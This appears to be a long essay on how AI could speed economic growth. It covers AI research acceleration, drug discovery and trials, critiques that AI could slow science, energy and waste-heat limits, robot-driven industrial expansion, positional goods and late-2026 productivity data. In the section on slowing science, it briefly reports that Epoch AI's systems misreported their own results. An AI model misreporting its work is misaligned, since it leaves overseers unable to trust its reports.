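Better software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company cannot run more experiments, tripling the pace of software progress takes 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which brings the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report roughly a 12-fold gain.

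If that is right, researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, a question Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations could not settle. But the estimate is fragile. The measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. Anthropic also redacted much of the material METR found most informative, more than half of it, so outsiders cannot check the central claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the doubling but notes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

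The tests and METR's estimate are compatible if AI now does most of the work and people still supply a small but essential part. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but that AI cannot yet design its own successor without help. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe were mostly failures of direction. A few percent of the decisions can therefore limit progress, and how much further the pace can rise will depend on how soon AI takes them over. Researchers disagreed about this before the recent results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that university researchers were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at AI companies.

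### From a target to an approved drug

Biologists already use AI widely. Epoch AI found in *Our latest work* that 17 percent of new biology papers posted before peer review acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Whether patients benefit sooner depends on what happens after a discovery.

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, called a hit, then develop it into a more promising compound, called a lead, and adjust the lead's chemistry. After animal tests, a Phase I trial checks safety and dosage in a small group of people. A Phase II trial looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and a larger Phase III trial compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Finally, a regulator reviews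 the results.

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010), a study from the drug company Eli Lilly, estimated what each stage of drug development takes. The costs below include spending on projects that fail.

| Stage | Years | Projects that pass | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hit | 1 | 80% | $24 million |
| Turning the hit into a lead | 1.5 | 75% | $49 million |
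| Improving the lead | 2 | 85% | $146 million |
| Animal tests | 1 | 69% | $62 million |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% | $128 million |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% | $185 million |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% | $235 million |
| Review | 1.5 | 91% | $44 million |
| Total | 13.5 | | $873 million |

These figures are old, and costs have risen since. Adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited roughly doubles the total. The table also leaves out the research that identifies the target. But it does show that the biggest hurdle is Phase II, where most drugs turn out not to work well enough. Multiplying the last four pass rates gives 0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91, or about 12 percent, so companies put 8 or 9 drugs into trials for each one that regulators approve.

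So far AI has mainly shortened the first three stages. The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule, and says it had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports an early Phase II trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the margins of error overlap.

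Other results are mixed. In May 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug it had picked out with AI to treat a rare disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had succeeded in Phase III. Its inventors used physical simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

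Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), looked at all the trials they could find. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase I, 21 passed, far above the usual rate. Only 4 of the 10 that had completed Phase II passed, which is about normal. This pattern would fit AI being good at designing safe molecules but no better than people at choosing targets that matter for the disease. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, and companies may have started with easy targets.

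### If discovery took no time

If AI made the first three stages instant and free but changed nothing else, a drug would take 9 years instead of 13.5. Patients would get each new drug 4.5 years sooner, a large benefit for those who would otherwise have died waiting. But this would be a one-time gain, like a level effect on income, and the time saved would not by itself increase the number of new drugs each year.

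A lasting rise requires companies to put more drugs into trials or choose better ones. The table compares some possibilities using estimates by Paul and colleagues.

| What AI changes | Years per drug | Drugs entering trials per approval | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 8.6 | $873 million |
| Discovery is instant and free | 9 | 8.6 | $654 million |
| Half of drugs pass Phase II | 13.5 | 5.8 | $683 million |
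| Both of these | 9 | 5.8 | $534 million |
| Discovery is instant and free, and no drug fails | 9 | 1 | $250 million |

Raising the pass rate in Phase II trials from 34 to 50 percent would save nearly as much money as making drug discovery free. Choosing the right target is therefore very valuable, but AI-designed drugs have yet to show an advantage there.

Even with perfect foresight, shown in the last row, the same total spending would buy about 3.5 times as many drugs, well short of Amodei's tenfold speed-up, because someone still has to pay for the trials that show they work. A count of drugs can understate progress, since one cure is worth many medicines that prolong life by a few weeks. But if each drug takes nine years, few of those that AI begins to design in 2027 could reach patients before 2036, so radical change within 5 to 10 years depends on faster trials.

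### The case for faster trials

Amodei accepts this and thinks trials could shrink to about a year in total. He argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug prolongs life by a few months, and only a huge study can distinguish such a small benefit from chance.

The statistics support him. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is:

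patients per group = 16 ÷ (effect ÷ normal variation between patients)²

If a drug improves patients' scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, a trial needs 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 patients per group. A trial of a drug with five times that effect needs 16 per group. If AI found cures instead of slight improvements, trials could be smaller and cheaper, and companies could run many more of them.

But a large effect does not shorten every trial. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia, doctors have to wait until some people in the untreated group develop it. Small trials also miss rare harms. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A regulator could approve the drug early and watch for such harms afterwards, but some patients would face more risk so that others could be treated sooner.

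Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and thinks two months would have been possible. The vaccines show how much faster the process can go when governments want it to, but they had two unusual advantages that a drug for a slow disease lacks. Covid-19 was spreading so fast that enough people in the placebo group fell ill within months to test the vaccines, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

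Better substitutes for trials would help more. If doctors could trust a blood test to show early that a drug was slowing a disease, they would not have to wait for the disease to run its course. Amodei also hopes for simulations that predict how people will respond. But researchers can only learn whether to trust such a test or simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens to real patients. That requires slow trials first, though each good substitute could then speed up many later ones. Big gains are therefore more plausible over 20 years than over five.

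### Diagnosis without new drugs

AI can also help patients by making better use of existing medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft AI published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they were ready to make a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and the doctors, who could use reference materials, 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

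The second comparison matters more, because few patients have a disease that would puzzle a panel of specialists. A simulated patient also answers every question clearly, whereas a real one may be confused, frightened or unable to return for a test. A correct diagnosis helps only if there is a treatment. Even so, better diagnosis could benefit patients much sooner than a new drug, which needs nine years of tests and trials.

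### Could AI slow science down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the test of AI agents described above, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI could slow scientific progress. They note that scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but progress has not sped up to match. They think the main obstacle is absorbing and testing new findings, so helping scientists write more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when the cars are queuing at a toll booth.

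The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, submissions doubled between January and July 2026. arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month. Some of these papers contain real advances, but readers have to find them among the rest.

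Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors and lost understanding. A common mistake in machine learning is letting information about the test answers into the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. They have collected more than 600 affected papers from 30 fields. Researchers may also lose the incentive to look for a better theory when a model already predicts well. Astronomers who believed that the Sun circled the Earth could predict the planets' positions fairly well by adding more circles to their model, and AI would have helped them add more.

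*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of another danger, that scientists crowd into the same topics. The study covers 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and uses their keywords to measure how concentrated researchers' attention is. Concentration barely changed for 27 years, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models. A score of 0 means that all keywords are equally common, and 1 means that a single keyword accounts for everything. More than half of the researchers who switched fields moved into AI. After each breakthrough, the number of ideas in use grew and then fell back, more steeply each time.

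The study counts nouns as ideas, which is a crude measure because a field can drop a word when it finds a better one. More importantly, it mostly shows what happens when AI is a popular research topic, not what happens when chemists or doctors use AI as a tool. Lu and colleagues found the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold, but also after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of photographing frozen molecules that does not rely on AI. Crowding seems to follow any great success. AI may make it worse by producing more successes, in which case faster discovery is part of the cause.

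The slowdown argument is strongest where checking a result takes longer than producing it. Lean removes that problem in mathematics because it lets a computer reject a wrong proof of any length. No such check exists for claims about proteins or patients, so a large number of plausible papers could delay good work in those fields. AI could help review papers, but people cannot yet leave reviewing to it, because Epoch AI's systems misreported their own results.

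Even correct results may not advance understanding. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accept that AI can solve major problems but regard solving them as a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. The methods and concepts that people develop while spending years on a hard problem are often worth more than the answer, and a proof 17 million lines long may provide only the answer.

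One reply is that understanding can come later. People simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared within a week, though that is still far more than most mathematicians would want to read. Another reply is that people can benefit from things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain.

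Whether losing human understanding would slow growth depends on who comes up with new ideas. If AI can build on its own results, progress does not have to wait for people to understand them, though their understanding is still valuable for other reasons. If people still have to choose the direction, as they did in the AI research that Kirgis and colleagues tested, they will eventually run short of good questions in a field that nobody understands.

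## Limits set by energy, land and status

If AI did nearly all research and physical work, it would supply the labour that is now scarce and much of the knowledge that is missing. Energy, land and raw materials would still be limited, and people would still compete for things that nobody can produce more of, such as a place among the top 1 percent.

### What post-scarcity means

In the strict sense, a good is post-scarce if there would be enough for everyone who wanted it even if it were free. Outdoor air meets this standard, and a copy of a song nearly does. An economy would be post-scarcity only if every good met it, which is impossible as long as two people can want the same house. In a weaker and more useful sense, a society is post-scarcity when everyone can get enough food, shelter, medicine and energy for a comfortable life at a cost too small to worry about.

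A good can be cheap even when its supply is limited. Tap water costs households in rich cities very little, even where farms and cities already take all the water the river can supply. Falling prices can also bring a limit closer by increasing use. If electricity became 90 percent cheaper and people spent twice as much on it, they would use 20 times as much.

GDP is a poor measure of this kind of abundance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a planet made of diamond. If people could reach it, diamond would soon be worth no more than sand.

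### How long energy use could grow

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 600 billion billion joules. Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts, of continuous power.

Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth reflects 29 percent of what reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 120,000 TW, which is some 6,300 times what people use. If energy use grows at a yearly rate *g*, it reaches that level after:

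years = ln(6,300) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the results for energy use that rises as fast as output, along with two lower thresholds. The first is roughly 6,000 TW, which *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates solar panels could supply if they covered all the world's land. The second is 500 TW, about the rate at which Earth is now gaining heat because of greenhouse gases.

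| Growth per year | Energy use reaches 500 TW | Reaches 6,000 TW | Reaches 120,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 165 years | 290 years | 440 years |
| 5% | 67 years | 120 years | 180 years |
| 30% | 12 years | 22 years | 33 years |

Explosive growth could run into physical limits within the lifetime of people alive today. But after 22 years of growth at 30 percent a year, world output would already be more than 300 times its present level.

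### Waste heat

The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, uses similar arithmetic to argue that growth must end. Nearly all the energy people use turns into heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Its temperature settles where the two sides of this equation balance:

absorbed sunlight + human heat = σ × Earth's surface area × temperature^4

The temperature is in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant. Murphy then adds 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect. If people released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the left side would double and the temperature on the right would increase by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 19 percent. The average surface temperature would rise from about 15°C to 63°C. Murphy calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

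At Murphy's growth rate, waste heat would make life impossible sooner, after about 300 years, by setting off a runaway greenhouse effect. Abbot and Malani (2025) cite climate models in which an extra 10 to 21 percent of sunlight, or somewhat more, has the same effect. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites a forecast of smaller but earlier warming, in which heat from urban areas raises surface temperatures by 0.4 to 0.9°C on a continental scale by 2100.

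Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. A solar-powered world would therefore run out of land before it overheated. Fossil fuels, which still supply 86 percent of the world's energy, add heat, and nuclear fusion would too.

### Can output grow without more energy?

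Murphy's dates depend on energy use continuing to rise, and economists reply that output need not use more energy. Abbot and Malani point out, for example, that television lets millions of people watch a single basketball game. They split the growth of energy use since 1965 into its parts:

energy growth = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

2.07 = 1.54 + 1.73 − 1.20 percent a year

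If the population stopped growing and the other two trends continued, energy use would rise by 0.53 percent a year, and the heat limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. If income per person also grew by 1.2 percent a year instead of 1.73, energy use would not rise at all. Energy use has grown more slowly than the economy over the longer term too. The Energy Institute reports that over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold and energy demand sixfold.

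This answer works well for growth at familiar rates, but much less well for explosive growth. If output rose by 30 percent a year and energy efficiency improved by 1.2 percent a year, energy use would take 35 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs, instead of 33 years without the efficiency gains. AI might speed up those gains, but Murphy notes that many machines have little room left to improve. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum.

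People could also spend more on things that use little energy, such as counselling or fine art. Murphy doubts that this shift can continue forever. Suppose half the economy depends on food, energy and materials, their supply stops growing, and total output still rises tenfold each century. Those resources would make up 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. He thinks necessities in limited supply could never become that cheap, because one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. If these resources always made up at least a quarter of the economy, it could only double before it stopped growing.

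In rich countries, food has already gone from most of a household's budget to a small part of it. But that happened while farmers were producing ever more food, so it is weak evidence of what happens once supply is fixed. Murphy is probably right about the very long run. In the economic model in Curtis and Lugauer's *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (2025), growth also continues only if people address waste heat. Abbot and Malani raise the possibility of moving power generation or heavy industry into space.

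### Robots that build robots

An economy would approach these limits soon only if it could build machines very quickly. Once robots can do physical work, factories can make the robots that build and staff more factories. Davidson and Rose Hadshar, at Forethought, call this an industrial explosion.

A robot could pay for itself in months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the cost of the best humanoid robots at about $100,000 and the yearly return on one at 200 percent, so it would earn back that cost in under six months. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) assumes a mass-produced robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Working day and night, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

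The economy as a whole would double more slowly than that. As robots become common, the price of their work falls, so each robot saves less money. Making more robots also requires steel, motors, chips and electricity, so the industries that supply these have to expand too.

Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast all industries could expand together. US government tables from 2017 record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the equipment each one owns. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers, then finds the fastest rate at which every industry could grow while supplying the rest. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. This result does not depend on new inventions. Growth would be much faster than today's because the economy could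 reinvest nearly everything it makes, whereas people now consume about four-fifths of output. If half the output went to people, output would double every 20 months.

Power stations would be the slowest part to copy in an economy that ran on solar power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how long each industry's equipment must run to produce what is needed, directly and indirectly, to replace it. The estimate is about 19 months for solar power, a month for machine tools and ten days for computing. Lighter panels designed to last one year instead of 25 could in principle cut the power system's doubling time to weeks, but this is only a design, and it uses materials nobody yet produces at scale.

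The figure for computing is less reassuring than it looks, because the tables measure equipment in dollars and don't show whether only a few companies know how to make it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* acknowledges that robots and chips, which have long supply chains, could limit growth more than energy does.

Mines could also be a bottleneck. Binder argues that even much higher mining costs would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. But an input's share of output is a poor guide to the damage a shortage would do, as the weak-link arithmetic for software showed. Building 1,000 TW of solar power would take about 880 million tonnes of copper, close to today's known reserves of 980 million. It would also take about twice the known reserves of tin. Companies usually find more reserves or redesign products to use other materials when prices rise, but that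 may not work for every metal. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

All these estimates assume robots that can do any physical job, and people who expect weak links to limit growth doubt that such robots will arrive soon. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. That would require people to be able to learn those tasks and willing to do them.

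Even with such robots, abundance would take time. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. At first, physical goods would become more expensive, because investors would outbid households for machinery and builders.

### Would natural limits stop an explosion?

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually stop growth, and ask whether this would happen before growth became explosive. They estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold, which is too low because they put current use at about twice the real figure. Buildings and towns cover 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the built-up area could grow 67-fold. They round this to a hundredfold and conclude that growth could still be explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. Even with a 67-fold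 limit, the world could grow by 30 percent a year for 16 years, so land and energy would end explosive growth early but not prevent it.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since farming began, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared along the way. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true probability is much lower, because they cannot find a specific resource that would run out before then. The rule also deserves little weight because it is based on a single event.

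Trammell and Korinek allowed for natural resources when they found that automating production would raise growth more than tenfold. Their formula is:

steady growth = technology growth ÷ income share of inputs that cannot be accumulated

Today those inputs are mainly workers, who earn about two-thirds of income, so technology growth of 1 percent supports total growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replaced workers, the only such input left would be natural resources, which earn about 5 percent of income, and the same technology growth would support total growth of 20 percent.

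This result requires the share to stay at 5 percent. If resources are essential and hard to replace, their owners' share will grow as machines multiply. This is Murphy's point about necessities, put in economic terms. By the same formula, growth would be 5 percent at a share of 20 percent, and 2 percent at 50 percent. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The share has not risen appreciably, and the rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so extracting them mainly takes energy. But the share is low in an economy where labour is still the scarce input, and could behave quite differently once labour is plentiful.

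### Land and housing

The world has room to build on 60 times as much land as it does now, so space for homes is short only in the places where people most want to live. Some of that shortage is physical, and some comes from planning rules.

The cost of an extra floor helps show whether building rules or scarce land limit a city's housing, since a taller building needs no more ground. Suppose flats in a city sell for $800,000 and adding one more floor to a planned building would cost $400,000 per flat. Developers would profit by building higher, so if they don't do so across the city, rules probably forbid it. If the extra floor would cost about $800,000 per flat, because very tall buildings are expensive, then land is the limit.

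AI can reduce construction costs, but this may not make homes cheaper where permits are scarce. If a city allows only 1,000 new flats a year, the price depends on what the 1,000 highest bidders will pay. If flats sell for $800,000 and robots cut the cost of building one from $400,000 to $200,000, the price stays the same and the landowner's gain rises from $400,000 to $600,000. If the city also lifted its height limits, builders would compete and the price would fall. But some residents would lose light or quiet, so the rules do have some benefit.

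AI might also change where people want to live. Driverless cars would make long journeys less tiresome, and people who no longer needed a job would not have to live near one. They might still pay to be near friends, restaurants and the sea.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth cannot satisfy wants of this last kind. He distinguished the material economy, which can produce more for everyone, from the positional economy. A positional good is one whose value depends on others having less of it, such as the best address in a city. Hirsch also included things that crowding spoils, such as a quiet beach.

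As people become richer and their material wants are met, they spend more of their income competing for positional goods. The supply of these goods does not grow, so prices rise or entry requirements get stricter. One person can get ahead by earning more or studying longer, but if everyone does so, no one gets ahead. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

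If ten families bid for a house with a sea view and all their incomes rise tenfold, the price rises about tenfold and the same family gets it. But sea views are scarce mainly because the coast is limited. Most owners would enjoy theirs just as much if others had one too, so builders could satisfy more people with taller blocks or artificial islands. The house is purely positional only for someone who wants a better view than the neighbours.

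A place at a top university fits Hirsch's argument better. AI tutors could give everyone excellent teaching, but only 1 percent of students can be in the top 1 percent. Hirsch saw that when more people have degrees, employers ask for higher ones, and people study longer to get the same jobs. If AI did most jobs, a degree might matter less for income and people would compete somewhat less for one, but only a few could have the prestige of a top university.

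New human-made art could become more plentiful, because people freed from paid work would have more time to paint, although nobody can produce another original Vermeer. The attention of an audience would still be limited, because a day has only 24 hours. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that people will stay in demand in sports and the arts, where it matters who is performing, and in childcare and religious services. The Foundation for American Innovation finds the same preference for people in cafés, which pay baristas for a job that machines can already do.

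Hirsch's argument applies much less to present hardship. A hungry person does not need others to eat less, and a vaccine works at least as well when the neighbours have had it too. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase takes 116 years at 2 percent growth, 47 years at 5 percent and 9 years at 30 percent. Without any gain in efficiency, producing ten times as much would use about 190 TW, roughly 3 percent of what solar panels on all land could supply. Material poverty could therefore end everywhere within the physical limits.

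Competition for status matters more for how much rich countries would gain from further growth. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that GDP reflects people's well-being less as they spend more of it on status. This competition need not make everyone miserable, because people can compete in many different ways. Someone with an ordinary house may be the best player in the chess club, and starting another club costs little.

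### Which wants AI could satisfy

The table sorts common wants by what would still limit them if AI and robots could do nearly all work. It covers what could be produced, but not who would receive it.

| Want | What would still limit it | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Enough food, clean water, light and heating | Energy and materials, far above present needs | Satisfy |
| Good teaching, legal advice and entertainment | Almost nothing, since software is easy to copy | Satisfy |
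| Freedom from housework | The supply of robots | Satisfy |
| A comfortable home somewhere | Materials and building permission | Satisfy |
| A home in a popular city | Sites and planning rules | Ease |
| Good health and a longer life | The time trials take, and diseases that may have no cure | Ease |
| Care in old age | A wish for human company | Ease |
| Frequent long-distance travel | Energy, and crowding at the destination | Ease |
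| The best house in town | There is only one | Not satisfy |
| A place in the top 1 percent | Arithmetic | Not satisfy |
| Fame | Other people's attention | Not satisfy |
| The love of a particular person | That person's choice | Not satisfy |

Some of these wants could move to another row as people's tastes change. An old person who is happy to talk to a machine can have as much company as they like, but one who wants a visit from a daughter still depends on her free time. She might have more of it if she no longer had to work.

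## How faster growth would reach ordinary life

The fifth premise of the argument is that ordinary people would share in the gains from faster growth. One way to test this is to revisit a forecast made as the Great Depression began. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He thought people would by then have most of what they needed and would want to work no more than 15 hours a week.

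### Why people still work more than 15 hours

Keynes's income forecast came true early, but his forecast of working hours was wrong. By 2011, British GDP per person was a little over five times its 1931 level, according to *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021). British men worked an average of about 48 hours a week in 1931 and 35 in 2011. Assuming pay rose in line with output, a man in 2011 could have earned the average income of 1931 by working about 7 hours a week, or twice that income by working 15, but most men worked longer and bought more.

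Economists have several explanations for why people work more than Keynes expected. Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also means that each hour off costs them more in lost earnings, and Keynes seems to have underrated the second effect. People also wanted things that nobody could buy in 1930, such as mobile phones. Keynes did foresee that people might satisfy their absolute needs, which they feel whatever others have, yet have no limit to their desire to be better off than others. Competition for positional goods may therefore have kept working hours high.

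Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames distribution, arguing that the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since the 1980s. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people with high earning power did not choose short hours either. By 2014, highly educated British men were spending more time in paid work than men with little education, reversing the old pattern. Work has also become less unpleasant. Robert Gordon, quoted on the blog The Roots of Progress, counted only 3 percent of American jobs as disagreeable by 2009.

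Keynes's prediction about working hours looks less mistaken when measured over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5 percent of his remaining waking hours in paid work, compared with 22.8 percent in 2011. Expected hours of leisure and housework rose by 58 percent, probably more than Keynes would have predicted, and about 70 percent of the increase came in retirement. Longer retirement helps explain why the working week stayed long, since people have to save for it.

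Growth therefore did bring more free time, mostly late in life. It took pensions and longer lives as well as higher wages.

### How long new technologies take to spread

A technology can raise incomes only once people use it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention to ordinary use, has often taken decades. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1900 and did not supply half until about 1920.

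The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the way factories were laid out. A steam engine turned a long shaft that drove every machine by belt, so the machines had to stand close to the shaft. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order the work required. This often required a new building and new working methods. Keynes noted the result, a 40 percent rise in American factory output per head from 1919 to 1925, or almost 6 percent a year, but did not connect it to electricity.

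Computers followed a similar path. Companies began buying them in the 1950s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth recovered in 1996.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so productivity appears to fall by 10 percent, although the ten are creating something valuable. The next year all 100 go back to production and, thanks to the redesign, make 120 units. Productivity appears to jump by a third, but the real improvement is 20 percent.

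In a 2021 paper, the three economists estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would put US total factor productivity (TFP) 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of a few years of weak figures, but it is also a convenient excuse, since the figures would look the same if AI were not very useful. Evidence that firms are reorganising their work, and not just buying subscriptions, would help to show whether the gains are delayed or AI is not very useful.

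### Who uses AI in late 2026

The Census Bureau's latest figures show that 25.0 percent of American businesses use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. The Bureau widened its question in November 2025, so these figures are not comparable with older ones.

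Surveys of workers find higher AI use than surveys of firms. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while 41 percent of people said they used generative AI for work. The gap exists partly because large employers adopt AI first. The firms that used it employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Some employees probably also use chatbots that their managers do not count.

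People who frequently use AI at work told the polling company Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but higher productivity does not necessarily raise profits. A worker who finishes a report an hour early does not raise profit unless the company has a use for the hour. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers. If every translation agency halves its costs with the same software, prices fall and profits may stay the same, so AI could be useful even if profits are flat.

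### The latest productivity figures

US productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2 percent in three months. That was the fastest rate since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures fluctuate, and the Bureau first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4 percent.

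It is difficult to say how much of this growth comes from AI. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. But the current period began almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2.3 percent rate is also barely above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947, so productivity growth has so far returned to normal after a weak decade.

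The AI boom also adds to GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, because a data centre counts towards GDP while builders are still working on it. Goldman Sachs estimates, as Lichtenberg reports, that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. The bank also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs beyond the industry's normal trend, while companies have blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023. The layoff figure leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling.

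Industry figures show some signs that AI is raising productivity. Output per worker is rising fast in a few industries that use AI heavily, while employment in them is falling, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). AI replacing workers could explain this pattern, but so could firms cutting back after hiring too many people. In manufacturing, productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the year. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that economists and policymakers still expect the large gains from AI spending to come later.

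### Gains that GDP leaves out

People could benefit from AI in ways that GDP does not measure. Suppose a family that pays a tutor $1,000 a year switches to an equally good free AI tutor and spends the money on a holiday. GDP stays the same because spending on the holiday replaces spending on the tutor, but the family now has both tutoring and a holiday. A poorer family that would have paid at most $200 for a tutor gets a service worth $200 to it, and GDP again does not change. In principle, statisticians could treat the free tutor as a fall in the price of tutoring, but they rarely link a free service to the paid one it replaces.

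A longer life can even lower GDP per person. Imagine a country where everyone lives to 80, works from 20 to 65 and produces $150,000 in each working year. Averaged over all ages:

GDP per person = $150,000 × 45 ÷ 80 ≈ $84,000

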